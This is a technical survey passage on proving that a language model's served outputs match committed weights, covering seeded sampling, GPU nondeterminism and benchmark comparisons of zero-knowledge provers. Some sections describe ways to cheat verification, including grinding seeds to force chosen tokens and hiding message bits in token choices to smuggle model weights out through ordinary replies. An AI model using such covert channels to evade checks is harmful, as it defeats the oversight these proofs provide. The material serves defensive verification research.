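Correct scores reveal little about where a text came from. A provider could write an advertisement by hand, run the model over it and prove the resulting scores. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) raises the same objection to methods that compare records of a model's internal values. It also describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the serving software from choosing the most likely tokens, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters as a result. A proof of the scores alone wouldn't reveal a fault like this, because it doesn't check how the software uses the scores to choose tokens.

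Plain sampling gives every token some chance, so checking that each token is allowed helps only if the sampling rule excludes some tokens. Providers often use top-k, which keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, or top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, top-p at 0.9 keeps A, B and C. But three permitted tokens at each of 100 positions still allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ texts. A provider could let a smaller model choose among the permitted tokens, or always take the least likely of them, and still pass the check.

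Anyone who controls the choice of token can also hide a message in it, since picking between two permitted tokens conveys one bit. An attacker could use this to smuggle a model's weights out in ordinary replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to detect this kind of theft.

A seed removes this freedom. Sampling software expands the seed into a stream of numbers that look random, and the same seed always gives the same stream. If both parties compute exactly the same scores, only one token can pass at each position, as with greedy decoding.

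### From a seed to a token

Inverse transform sampling lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. The software draws a number u between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose segment contains it. In other words, it chooses the smallest i for which

p₁ + p₂ + … + pᵢ > u.

In the example, the segments end at 0.644, 0.881, 0.968 and 1. If u is 0.9, the software chooses C.

The Gumbel-max rule draws a separate random number uᵢ for every token and converts it to Gumbel noise, gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ). It then chooses the token with the largest zᵢ + T × gᵢ, where zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature. With T = 1 and the random numbers below, it chooses B.

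| Token | Score | Random number | Gumbel noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 1.81 |
| B | 1 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| D | −1 | 0.20 | −0.48 | −1.48 |

This method picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. The token with the largest total also has the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ) / exp(zᵢ/T). These values behave like waiting times for buses that arrive at random on different routes, where exp(zᵢ/T) is the average number of buses per hour on route i. The chance that route i's bus comes first is its share of all the buses, exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), which is the softmax formula.

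According to Karvonen and colleagues, most serving programs use Gumbel-max because it runs faster on GPUs. The two methods give each token the same probability, but they can turn the same seed into different tokens. The provider and the verifier therefore have to agree on the method as well as the seed.

### What sampling adds to the proof

Inverse transform sampling needs an exponential for every token in the vocabulary. Solberg's *Sable* looks these up in a table and stores them as whole-number weights, with 4,096 for the highest-scoring token. The weights in the example become 4,096, 1,507, 554 and 204, which add up to 6,361. *Sable* multiplies this total by u, which avoids dividing each weight by the total. For u = 0.9 the result, rounded down, is 5,724. This lies between the sum of the first two weights, 5,603, and the sum of the first three, 6,157, so the token is C. The proof has to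 establish the sums, the product and two inequalities.

This takes 21 committed values and 18 range checks per generated token, plus one lookup per vocabulary entry for the exponentials. Greedy decoding needs as many comparisons as there are lookups here, so random sampling adds very little to a proof of the whole forward pass. The rounding changes the distribution slightly, because a token less than about 1/8,192 as likely as the top one gets a weight of zero and can never appear.

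Gumbel-max needs two logarithms and a separate random number for every vocabulary entry. If the seed is public, the verifier can generate the random numbers itself. Song's *FlashProve-Next* derives them from a secret key, so the proof has to cover the hashing that produces them. To reduce this work, Song divides the vocabulary into buckets of 32 tokens, chooses a bucket by Gumbel-max using each bucket's total probability, and then chooses a token inside it by inverse transform sampling. A vocabulary of 151,936 tokens has 4,748 buckets. One run of the hash function's basic step supplies random numbers for 16 buckets, so each checked token takes 298 runs, including one for the choice inside the bucket. By Song's count, generating a separate random number for every token would require about 56 times as much hashing.

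Top-k and top-p are simpler to prove with a threshold than with the sorted list usually used to describe them. A prover could supply the sorted list and prove that it is in order and contains the original scores, but this adds another value and another comparison for every vocabulary entry. For top-k, the prover can instead prove a cut-off score in the same way that *Sable* does when it selects experts.

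For top-p, Song uses the fact that a token is permitted if the more likely tokens have a total probability below p. In the example, A and B add up to 0.881, below the limit of 0.9, so C is permitted, but adding C brings the total to 0.968, so D is excluded. The result differs from the sorted version only in keeping all tokens that tie at the threshold.

These savings matter more in Song's system than in *Sable*, because Song's proofs cover only a sample of the forward pass, so token sampling accounts for a larger share of the work. An earlier version of the design needed about 218 committed values per vocabulary entry for each checked token, or 33 million in total. Song's target is 13 to 24 per entry.

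### Why the provider must not choose the seed

If a provider may try K seeds, it can obtain a token of probability p with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

For p = 0.01, this is 63% with K = 100 seeds and over 99% with 500. The proof would be valid every time, because the token follows from the scores and the stated seed.

Trying seeds takes little computing. The scores for the first token don't depend on the seed, so the provider can compute them once and repeat only the sampling step. For a short answer, it can run the model once over the text it wants and then test seeds against those scores. If the answer has five tokens with a 10% chance each, the provider needs 100,000 seeds on average, which is feasible. Forcing a particular 1,000-token text is usually impossible, but the provider could force an opening "yes" or "no" and let the model generate the rest.

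The simplest remedy is to let the customer supply the randomness. In *Sable*, the customer sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The seed is a hash of the nonce, the weight commitment, the prompt and the decoding settings. This takes almost no extra work, but the provider must not be able to change any other part of the input after seeing the nonce. For example, if the provider adds a system prompt containing the current time, it could try a different seed with each small change to that text.

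The customer also gains some control. If the model is openly published, a customer could try nonces on their own computer until one produced an embarrassing reply, then request that reply from the provider with a valid proof. If the model is secret, a customer could learn the scores faster than by ordinary sampling. The customer could search for nonces that give a chosen u and locate the boundary between A and B at 0.644 by repeated halving. Ten requests would locate it to about one part in a thousand, whereas it would take hundreds of thousands of ordinary replies to estimate the probability that accurately by counting.

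Combining a number from each party prevents this, as long as the provider commits to its number before it sees the customer's. Otherwise the provider could try many numbers of its own. The commitment requires an extra exchange of messages before each request, unless the provider commits to a long list of numbers in advance.

A public random source, or randomness beacon, publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times. Neither party can choose the numbers, but the prompt has to be fixed before the number appears. If the source publishes every 30 seconds, a request waits 15 seconds on average. The parties also have to agree on which number to use, or the provider could delay the request until a favourable one appeared. They also have to trust that nobody learned the numbers early.

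The last remedy is a verifiable random function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The owner of the key can prove that an output is the only correct one for a given input. If the provider commits to a key in advance and applies the function to the customer's nonce, the customer can't predict the seed and the provider can't choose it. The proof then also has to cover one evaluation of the function per reply, which is a small addition. If the random numbers also have to stay secret, the proof must cover all the hashing that produces them.

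Song's committed key serves much the same purpose, but the input also includes a number that the provider draws after receiving the request. That number stops customers from reusing a nonce to probe the model's scores with the same noise. It also lets the provider try as many seeds as it likes, which Song's guarantee explicitly doesn't cover. A counter would remove that choice, but Song rejects it because it would show customers how many requests the service was handling.

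None of these remedies can force a provider to answer. A provider that dislikes a reply can report an error and wait for the customer to try again with a new nonce. If the model outputs "yes" to a question half the time, a single retry raises the chance of a "yes" to 75%. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals for each prompt, or send nonces only after the provider has committed to answering. A customer could also retry with the same nonce, which leaves the seed unchanged.

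### What existing systems prove

Most systems avoid these problems by proving only greedy decoding, as Gailly and colleagues do in DeepProve. By default, FlashProve checks only the single highest-scoring token after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but Solberg notes that this applies a looser test than greedy choice and that FlashProve doesn't check sampling.

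Wang's ZK-DeepSeek includes a proof of top-k selection, which DeepSeek's models use to send each token to a few experts. A similar step could restrict the choice of output tokens, but proving a random choice would also require a seed and a rule for turning the seed into a token.

Two designs from November 2026 prove sampling at a temperature above zero, with a seed that is part of the proved statement. *Sable* proves that every token of a reply follows from the seed. Because of the customer's nonce, the provider cannot choose that seed except by refusing requests. In Solberg's tests on a small model, the verifier rejected proofs whose tokens did not follow from the seed. *Sable* supports temperature but not top-k or top-p, and it suits only models with public weights.

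Song's design hides the weights and supports top-p. Song ran it on Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million weights. The design doesn't support top-k, which Qwen3 uses by default, and customers can't choose their own temperature. In tests with an ordinary serving program, the new sampling rule slowed generation by 3.8% to 7.2%, not counting the proof.

The larger weakness is that Song's proof checks only 105 randomly chosen tokens. If half the tokens in a reply broke the sampling rule, the checks would miss all of them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. But one wrong token can reverse the meaning of an answer. If a provider changed one token in a 40-token reply and each check picked a token at random, all 105 checks would miss it about 7% of the time. The provider could privately make new proofs until one passed, which would take about 14 attempts on average. Song says the design doesn't prevent small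 changes like this. It does check required data formats, such as valid JSON, at every token.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual number as two to eight. A provider could save more by skipping the check and sending the draft tokens directly. A seeded-token proof would catch this wherever a draft token differs from what the main model would have chosen.

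A provider that honestly uses speculative decoding can also fail such a proof. The standard method accepts a draft token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the token's probability under the main model and q is its probability under the draft model. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave too little probability. The final tokens follow the main model's distribution, but they depend on extra random numbers and on the draft model, so they generally aren't the tokens that ordinary sampling would produce from the same seed.

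A proof of the standard method would have to cover the draft model too. Suppose both models give a token a 3% chance, so the rule accepts it whenever it is proposed. A provider could then make the token appear every time by always proposing it. To rule this out, the provider would have to prove that it sampled the proposals correctly from the draft model using the seed.

Song avoids this by giving both models the same random numbers. The token the main model selects with those numbers is always the final one, and the draft model only predicts it. The reply is therefore identical to one generated without a draft model, so the proof doesn't need to cover the draft model. The speed-up depends on how often the predictions are right, which Song estimated with simulated scores for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The random difference between the two models' scores increases across the columns.

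| Sampling rule | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max with noise for every token | 95% | 85% | 59% |
| Buckets of 32 tokens | 87% | 74% | 48% |
| Inverse transform over the whole vocabulary | 55% | 30% | 21% |

Inverse transform sampling does badly because a small change in one token's probability moves the segments of all later tokens, so the same random number u can select a different token. With Gumbel-max, each token keeps its own noise, and the selected token changes only if another token's score becomes higher.

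With the success rates in the middle column, and if each guess succeeded independently, a four-token draft would yield about 3.7 tokens per pass of the main model with noise for every token, 3.0 with buckets and 1.4 with inverse transform sampling. Song hasn't measured these rates on real models. If real models have similar rates, a provider that used *Sable*'s sampling rule would have a simple proof but lose most of the benefit of speculative decoding.

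## What if the served model and the proved model compute different numbers?

On real servers, the same prompt and weights often produce different replies, even with greedy decoding or a fixed seed. This happens because GPUs round their results and the order in which they add numbers varies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding on Qwen3-235B, an open model. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

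A mismatch between the two models' numbers is a problem because a proof is exact and has to fix one way of doing the arithmetic. Most proof systems use an integer version of the model, while providers serve a floating-point one.

### Why the order of additions matters

Floating-point addition isn't associative, which means the result can depend on the order of the operations. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, and near 100,000,000, neighbouring numbers are 8 apart. So 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the computer subtracts first and adds the 1 afterwards, it gets 1.

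GPUs regroup sums to keep all their cores busy. Suppose a GPU has to add 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1. One core working from left to right gets 1. Two cores that each take half the list get 100,000,000 and −100,000,000, which add up to 0. The correct answer is 2. Errors in a real model are usually much smaller than this, but a forward pass involves billions of additions.

The order in which a GPU adds numbers changes because of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. A kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) may split each dot product between several cores when there are few requests, but it can give each core whole dot products when there are many. The size of the batch depends on how many other customers are using the service, which a customer can't see. Another common explanation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines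 Lab found that this isn't the cause in language models, which rarely use operations that depend on the finishing order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

The hardware and software also affect the order of addition. The multiplication units of an A100 GPU add eight products at a time, and other GPU generations group them differently, as Cankaya (2026) explains in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. Different A100 cards gave identical results in Cankaya's tests. But moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, changed a model's intermediate values by 1% to 5%.

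### From a rounding error to a different reply

Most of these changes have no visible effect, because greedy decoding picks a different token only if the top two scores are nearly equal. Coarse number formats make a different pick more likely. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. A score of 20.06 becomes 20 and a score of 20.07 becomes 20.125, so a difference of 0.01 before rounding can grow to 0.125 and reverse the order of two tokens.

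In the Feynman test, all 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After that, the texts diverged further. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two versions of a reply often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, the next usually followed almost immediately.

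The effect on quality seems to vary widely. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the 1,319 school maths problems of the GSM8K test at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports much larger effects for a small reasoning model. Changing the GPU type, the number of GPUs or the batch size shifted its accuracy by about 9% and the length of its output by about 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models write long texts, so an early change has more chances to affect the answer.

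### What this means for a proof

In the statement y = F(W, x, r), the weights, prompt and seed fully determine the output. Xin and colleagues add the state of the batch as another input for an ordinary server. A proof that leaves out the batch state can't describe exactly what the server did.

Defining F with integers avoids this, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows. Wang's ZK-DeepSeek, for example, represents all weights and constants as integers. But the integer version sometimes ranks a different token first. On Wikipedia text, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top token as the bfloat16 version at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, Solberg cites mismatches at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text.

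Suppose a provider serves the floating-point model but proves the integer one. If each token matched independently with a probability of 93.2%, the better of the two FlashProve figures, a 100-token reply would match in full less than one time in a thousand. Real replies would probably match more often, since a model's predictions tend to be more confident on text it generated. Even so, an honest provider could not prove some of its replies.

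These failures can also leak information, because whether a proof exists depends on the model's hidden intermediate values. According to Song, any nonzero rate of such failures breaks strict zero knowledge after enough requests.

A provider can address the mismatch by serving the integer model itself, making its floating-point server deterministic, proving the floating-point arithmetic exactly, or accepting results within a stated margin. The second and third options are linked, because the provider must fix or record the order of additions to prove the arithmetic exactly.

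### Serving the integer model

*Sable*'s server runs the same integer function that the proof covers. Every honest reply within the function's limits therefore has a valid proof, but customers get a model slightly different from the original. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has 8.3% higher perplexity than the bfloat16 original. Solberg attributes about a third of this increase to the 8-bit numbers used to compare tokens in attention. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a better choice of scales removed 53% of the perplexity gap without adding computation to the proof. The integer versions of that model and Qwen3-32B scored within 1.7 points of the originals on GSM8K and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

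Integers don't have to cause this much loss. zkLLM's 16-bit models lost far less, but zkLLM needs a larger and slower field.

Solberg's server is also slower than a standard one. Its timings imply that it takes about 1.3 seconds to process a 4,080-token prompt, while a standard program takes 0.46 seconds for 4,096 tokens on the same type of GPU. Some of this gap may come from the new serving software rather than the integer arithmetic, since GPUs can multiply 8-bit integers quickly.

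In principle, a provider could recover some speed with speculative decoding, using the floating-point model to draft tokens and the integer model to make the final choice. At the mismatch rates above, their choices would differ about once every 7 to 15 tokens, so long drafts would waste computation.

### Making serving deterministic

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by fixing the order of additions. When attention combines 1,000 cached tokens, a standard kernel might split them into four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and leave them whole on a busy one. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the piece size instead. If the size is 256, it always splits the tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With such kernels, all 1,000 runs of the Feynman prompt gave the same text. The fixed order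 can leave cores idle when there are few requests, which makes serving slower.

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes based on this approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang version.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, rewrote its kernels to reduce the loss of speed. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), one attention kernel processes each text on a single part of the GPU, while another splits a text across several parts when some would otherwise be idle. Both kernels add numbers in the same order. The report calls the overhead "minimal" overall and "negligible" for decoding, but gives no percentages.

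LLM-42, the system from Gond and colleagues, keeps most of the standard kernels and corrects their output. It generates tokens as usual, then reprocesses a block of recent tokens in a fixed-size batch. Most kernels always add numbers in the same order for a given batch size, so this second pass is reproducible. If the two passes disagree, LLM-42 keeps the tokens before the first difference, takes the next one from the second pass and regenerates the rest. It also replaces the cached keys and values with those from the second pass, since small errors there could affect later tokens.

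Only requests that need determinism go through this check. Larger blocks make checking more efficient but waste more work after a mismatch. Recomputed tokens amounted to 6.8% with blocks of 32 and 46% with blocks of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks small blocks from several requests together. *CoRun* (2026) also relies on fixed batch sizes, but it pads each batch during generation, so it doesn't need a second pass.

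Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The order of additions often changes only because the server switches between kernels or settings as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that control this switching, holds them constant, and tunes those constants for the expected traffic. If the traffic changes and the settings aren't retuned, serving can be up to 4.17 times slower than with the right settings.

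Cankaya's method leaves the variation in place and records its causes, which are the GPU type, the exact weights, the division of work between GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each forward pass. Only the batch size normally changes during serving, so the provider has to record one extra number per pass. If a pass mixes prompts with generation, the provider also has to record their lengths. With this information, someone who has the weights can reproduce the calculation bit for bit using unmodified kernels. The exceptions were a few kernels for quantised weights in which the order of operations depends on which cores finish first.

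The person checking doesn't need the same GPU as the one that served the model. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs. For a 4,000-token text, it matched all 71 million values Cankaya compared in an attention block of Qwen3-4B. The program doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models.

### How much speed determinism costs

The published measurements use different models and loads, and some report time while others report throughput.

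| System | Measured by | Test | Result compared with normal serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 short replies, Qwen3-8B | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | LMSYS | 256 requests, Qwen3-8B | 34% more time on average |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Gond and colleagues | 4,096 requests, Llama-3.1-8B | 24% to 36% lower throughput |
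| SGLang's deterministic mode | Xin and colleagues | Models with 30 and 70 billion weights, four GPUs | 1.59 to 6.34 times the latency per token |
| vLLM's deterministic mode | Xin and colleagues | Same models | 2.83 to 10.3 times the latency per token |
| LLM-42, with 2% of requests deterministic | Gond and colleagues | 12 requests per second, Llama-3.1-8B | 3% higher median latency |
| Detent | Xin and colleagues | Models with 30 and 70 billion weights, four GPUs | 1.01 to 1.22 times the median latency per token |

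Some of the differences come from the choice of measure. LMSYS's 34% increase in time corresponds to about 26% lower throughput, within the range Gond and colleagues found. Xin and colleagues' largest slowdowns occurred on overloaded servers, where requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could answer them.

Reports of Thinking Machines Lab's result also differ. The lab's first version took 55 seconds, and better attention code reduced this to 42. LMSYS correctly describes the improved version as 61.5% slower than normal, which is equivalent to 38% lower throughput. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20%, but the lab reported that figure for the matrix-multiplication kernel alone. The kernel's loss also depends on the test. Gond and colleagues measured a 63% loss for one of Llama-3.1-8B's matrices.

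Software updates also affect how much deterministic mode slows a model down. At 12 requests per second, Gond and colleagues measured a median latency of 4.64 seconds for SGLang's deterministic mode, more than twice the normal 2.15 seconds. Xin and colleagues repeated the test with a newer version of SGLang and a faster type of H100, and found that it raised latency by only 39% to 49%.

Xin and colleagues' results are less favourable to LLM-42. They imply that with 2% of requests deterministic, its median latency at 12 requests per second was about 20% above normal, compared with the 3% that Gond and colleagues report. Xin and colleagues were comparing their own adaptation of LLM-42 with their own system, but in online tests the adaptation performed within 1.1% of the official version.

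### What determinism leaves to the prover

If serving is deterministic, someone with the weights and a matching setup can rerun a request and check whether every bit agrees. A customer of a secret model doesn't have the weights, so they still need a proof, and determinism doesn't reduce the work of proving floating-point arithmetic.

An exact proof for an A100 would have to reproduce how the GPU adds each group of eight products. The GPU finds the largest exponent in the group, shifts the other products to match, cuts off the bits that no longer fit and adds the shortened products. Applying the 8,192-by-8,192 layer from the earlier example to 1,024 tokens involves 8.6 billion such groups, compared with 8.4 million roundings for the integer version. Sumcheck's shortcut for matrix products doesn't remove this work, because it requires exact sums.

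Some proof systems support standard floating-point arithmetic. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025), a paper on verifiable inference, cites one called ZIP that supports 64-bit numbers. But GPUs don't follow the standard exactly. Cankaya found that the outputs of their exponential and square root circuits can differ from the correctly rounded result by up to two units in the last binary place. Cankaya's program imitates the exponential circuit by storing the GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input. A lookup argument with a table of that size wouldn't fit in a typical GPU's memory.

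Rounding also complicates proving a finished text in one pass. In floating-point arithmetic, that pass gives the same scores as token-by-token generation only if the server adds numbers in the same order both times. Thinking Machines Lab designed its attention method to meet this condition, and in Xin and colleagues' tests, Detent gave the same scores both ways. LLM-42 can use one order for the prompt and another for the reply, so an exact proof would have to follow both orders.

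### Accepting a margin

Song's *FlashProve-Next* proves that results from an ordinary floating-point server are close enough to the correct ones. For each calculation it samples, the proof starts from the server's own input values, computes a reference result and checks that the server's result lies within a rounding margin. Errors from earlier layers therefore don't accumulate, so the margins can stay small. In tests on five models, the checks rejected none of about 3.8 million honest results.

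A dishonest provider can use the margin to save work by leaving out tokens with very low attention weights, which may change the result by less than ordinary rounding does. Song estimated that on Qwen3-4B, a provider that knew in advance which tokens to leave out could save 12–15% of the computation at about 4,000 tokens and 34–55% at 16,000 to 32,000. If the proof also checks the total that softmax divides by, the savings fall to 6–8% and 19–37%, respectively.

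A verifier can also apply a margin to the tokens, as Karvonen and colleagues do when they rerun a model to check its output. But if the rule accepts any token whose score is close to the best one, the provider can choose among tokens with nearly equal scores. If one position in 20 has two acceptable tokens, a 1,000-token reply gives the provider about 50 choices, enough to hide a message of about 50 bits.

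## Which proving systems have been built for language models, and how do their results compare?

Researchers and companies have built provers for language models ranging from GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. The reported figures differ by factors of thousands, partly because some are for a complete model, while others are for a single component or a small test version, or are projections.

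### A faster prover for GPT-2

zkGPT, which Qu and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, proves a forward pass of GPT-2 on an ordinary server. Like several systems described above, it combines sumcheck with lookup arguments. Most of its speed comes from avoiding work that earlier provers did by the textbook method.

zkGPT's first saving is in folding the weight matrices. Folding normally multiplies every weight by a large random field element, which takes 8.4 million multiplications and 4.2 million additions for a 768-by-3,072 matrix. But zkGPT's weights are integers between 0 and 65,536, so the prover can list all the multiples of a random factor by repeated addition and look up each product. Separate lists for all 768 rows would take too long to prepare, so zkGPT builds the row factors from two sets of 32 numbers and lists the multiples for only one set.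 This takes 2.1 million additions, plus 2.4 million to add up the products. If a multiplication takes as long as five additions, the method is about ten times faster. In a test on one processor thread, the time to prove this matrix product fell from 0.25 to 0.037 seconds.

zkGPT also rounds less often. To compute a standard deviation for normalisation, a prover might round the mean, then the variance, then the square root, and prove each rounding with a range check. zkGPT combines the formulas and rounds only the final result, so it needs one check instead of three. In attention, this removes nearly 30% of the roundings. It never increases the rounding error, because the prover rounds the exact result once instead of rounding an already rounded number.

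The last change lets more processor cores work at once. Sumcheck-based provers usually go through a network layer by layer, and the cores spend much of their time waiting for each other. In zkGPT, the prover supplies all rounded results in advance as part of the witness, so the checks on different layers no longer depend on one another and can run in parallel.

With 32 threads on a 16-core processor, the proof took 21.8 seconds to make and 0.35 seconds to check. Without the improvements, the same machine needed 52.3 seconds. Rounding the model to integers raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 29.3 to 29.5.

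The proof covers a 32-token text. It starts from the list of numbers that represents each token, which the verifier also sees, and runs through GPT-2's blocks, the repeated units of attention and other layers. It doesn't show which token the model would choose next. Qu and colleagues treat zero knowledge as something a developer can add by masking the polynomials with random ones.

### Compilers for larger models

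zkGPT's methods fit one family of models, and a developer who wants to prove a different design has to adapt them. *ZKTorch* takes the general approach of the earlier compiler ZKML. It translates a standard model file into a small set of basic operations, each with its own proof method. It supports 61 types of layer, enough for image classifiers and speech recognisers as well as language models. Before translating, it simplifies the model. The activation function GELU, for example, appears in the file as eight separate arithmetic steps, which ZKTorch replaces with a single lookup.

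Proving a large model's computation takes many small proofs, which ZKTorch combines by accumulation. Suppose a prover has to show that 3 × 5 = 15 and 3 × 8 = 24. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and both parties add ten times the second claim to the first. The result is 3 × 85 = 255, which is true. If the prover had claimed 25 instead of 24, the right side would be 265 and the check would fail. One check replaces two, and more claims can be added the same way. When both factors differ between the claims, the prover also has to supply a correction term. Accumulation is usually less work than recursion.

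Earlier accumulation schemes added proofs to a running total one at a time. ZKTorch can also merge two running totals, so it can combine proofs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Combining 1,024 proofs takes ten rounds instead of 1,023 consecutive steps. This made proving up to six times faster.

ZKTorch proved Llama 2 7B from end to end, but only for a one-token input. The 22.85 MB proof took 2,645.5 seconds (44 minutes) to make and 100 seconds to check. Proving GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, took 23 minutes for two tokens. On GPT-2, ZKTorch took 599 seconds, compared with 3,601 for ZKML on the same machine.

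The one-token test understates how hard Llama would be to prove in use. ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights, took 6,270 seconds, more than twice as long as Llama. ResNet-50 has less than half a per cent as many weights as Llama, but it applies them at thousands of positions in the image. A language model also applies its weights at many positions when it processes a long text.

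Polyhedra Network's *zkPyTorch* describes another compiler, which takes models written in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. It converts them to integers and passes the resulting circuit to the company's own proof engine. For text, it proves the prompt and reply in one pass, as DeepProve does. Polyhedra Network reports about 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on a single processor thread, and a cosine similarity of 99.32% between the outputs of the integer model and the original.

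The announcement doesn't give the text length, proof size or verification time. By noze's calculation, a 1,000-token answer would take more than 41 hours on one core if the time per token stayed constant. The announcement also reports 6.3 seconds for the image classifier VGG-16, while the company's preprint reports the 2.2 seconds mentioned earlier.

### Designs that prove a model in pieces

ZK-DeepSeek is designed for the largest model of any of these systems. Yunxiao Wang converted DeepSeek-V3 to integers, which increased its size from 680 GB to 2.5 TB, and wrote proof circuits for each type of operation. The system proves small pieces of each operation, and the recursive merging described earlier would combine these proofs into a single proof of 32 to 36 KB for the whole model.

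Wang calls ZK-DeepSeek "fully SNARK-verifiable", but the published tests don't include a proof of a complete forward pass. Wang reports timings for only eight components, each on an input of 24 tokens. One softmax step took 11 hours, and the selection of experts took 41 minutes. The only matrix product among them, with a matrix of 3.7 million weights, took about 57 hours (204,138 seconds) on a desktop computer. At the same time per weight, the 37 billion weights that DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token would take about 65 years. Wang expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster.

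About 95% of the 57 hours went into proofs about the weight matrix alone. Wang argues that a prover can reuse these proofs for later requests, which would reduce the time for this product to about two and a half hours. But the weight proofs contain sums weighted by powers of a random number z, and the check on the product is sound only if the prover fixes the result before it learns z. A prover that reuses an old weight proof already knows z, so it can search for a wrong result that passes the check. Reusing the proofs would be sound only if the design prevented this.

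NanoZK also divides the model, but keeps the proofs of the pieces separate. Zhaohui Wang splits each block into attention and a feed-forward part, which processes each position independently, and each part has a proof of about 3.5 KB. A chain of hashes fixes the order of the commitments that link neighbouring proofs. The verifier computes the hashes directly, which avoids the roughly 25,000 constraints per layer needed to prove them.

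The measured results come from small models on one CPU:

| Width of the model | Attention, proving time | Attention, verification time | Full block, proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.9 s | 0.013 s | 6.1 s |
| 64 | 22.0 s | 0.37 s | 39.5 s |
| 128 | 92.9 s | 1.75 s | 94.2 s |
| 256 | 184.3 s | 3.40 s | Out of memory |

For GPT-2's width of 768, Wang projects that proving attention on a GPU would take 25 seconds and a full block 68 seconds. Proving all 12 blocks in turn would then take about 14 minutes. These projections look optimistic. Wang assumes that the work grows with the square of the width and that a GPU is 15 to 30 times faster, but applying those assumptions to the 184 seconds measured at a width of 256 gives 55 to 110 seconds for attention alone.

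NanoZK's proofs are also slow to verify. The proofs for a full GPT-2 would total only 83 KB, but Wang projects that checking them would take about six minutes on one thread. An auditor could save time by checking only the layers where errors affect the output most. On GPT-2, checking half the layers this way covered 65% of the model's total sensitivity to errors, compared with 54% for a random half. A provider that knew which layers the auditor would skip could change those freely, so the auditor has to choose after the provider has committed to all the intermediate values.

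OpenLLM, from Yang and colleagues, has a proof protocol for each operation, and developers can combine these protocols for any model architecture. Its main competitors are interactive protocols, which prove non-linear functions quickly but exchange large amounts of data with the verifier. In Qu and colleagues' tests, one such protocol took 112 seconds for GPT-2 and transferred 2.24 GB. Only participants in the exchange can check the result, so a customer could not pass the proof on to a court or a regulator. OpenLLM's proofs need no such exchange. In tests of single operations and complete inference, Yang and colleagues report smaller proofs and faster verification than earlier systems, with proving speeds competitive with the interactive protocols.

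### Attestable's results on a GPU

The fastest of these results come from Attestable, an Israeli start-up. Three mathematicians founded it in 2025, and it raised $20 million in its first funding round, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. When it launched in August 2026, the company wrote that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been "considered impossible" and that it had solved the problem.

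Its technical post, which noze examined, more cautiously labels the benchmarks "alpha results". The rate mentioned earlier for Gemma 4 31B, 53 tokens per second for a 16,000-token text, means that proving takes about five minutes. The proofs are between 4.35 and 7.92 MiB in size and take 157 to 648 milliseconds to check on a CPU.

Attestable converts the matrix products to 8-bit integers but proves the functions between them in floating-point arithmetic, which most other systems avoid. According to the post, the integer conversion and the 16,000-token limit are temporary.

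The proof system, the field and the prover's memory requirements aren't public, and the post includes no soundness analysis. According to noze, nobody outside the company could rerun the benchmarks as of 12 August. These gaps make it hard to tell why verification takes less time than in *Sable*, which needs 40 seconds to check a proof for a text of similar length. The difference could come from a final layer of recursion or from a weaker guarantee, like that of Song's sampled proofs.

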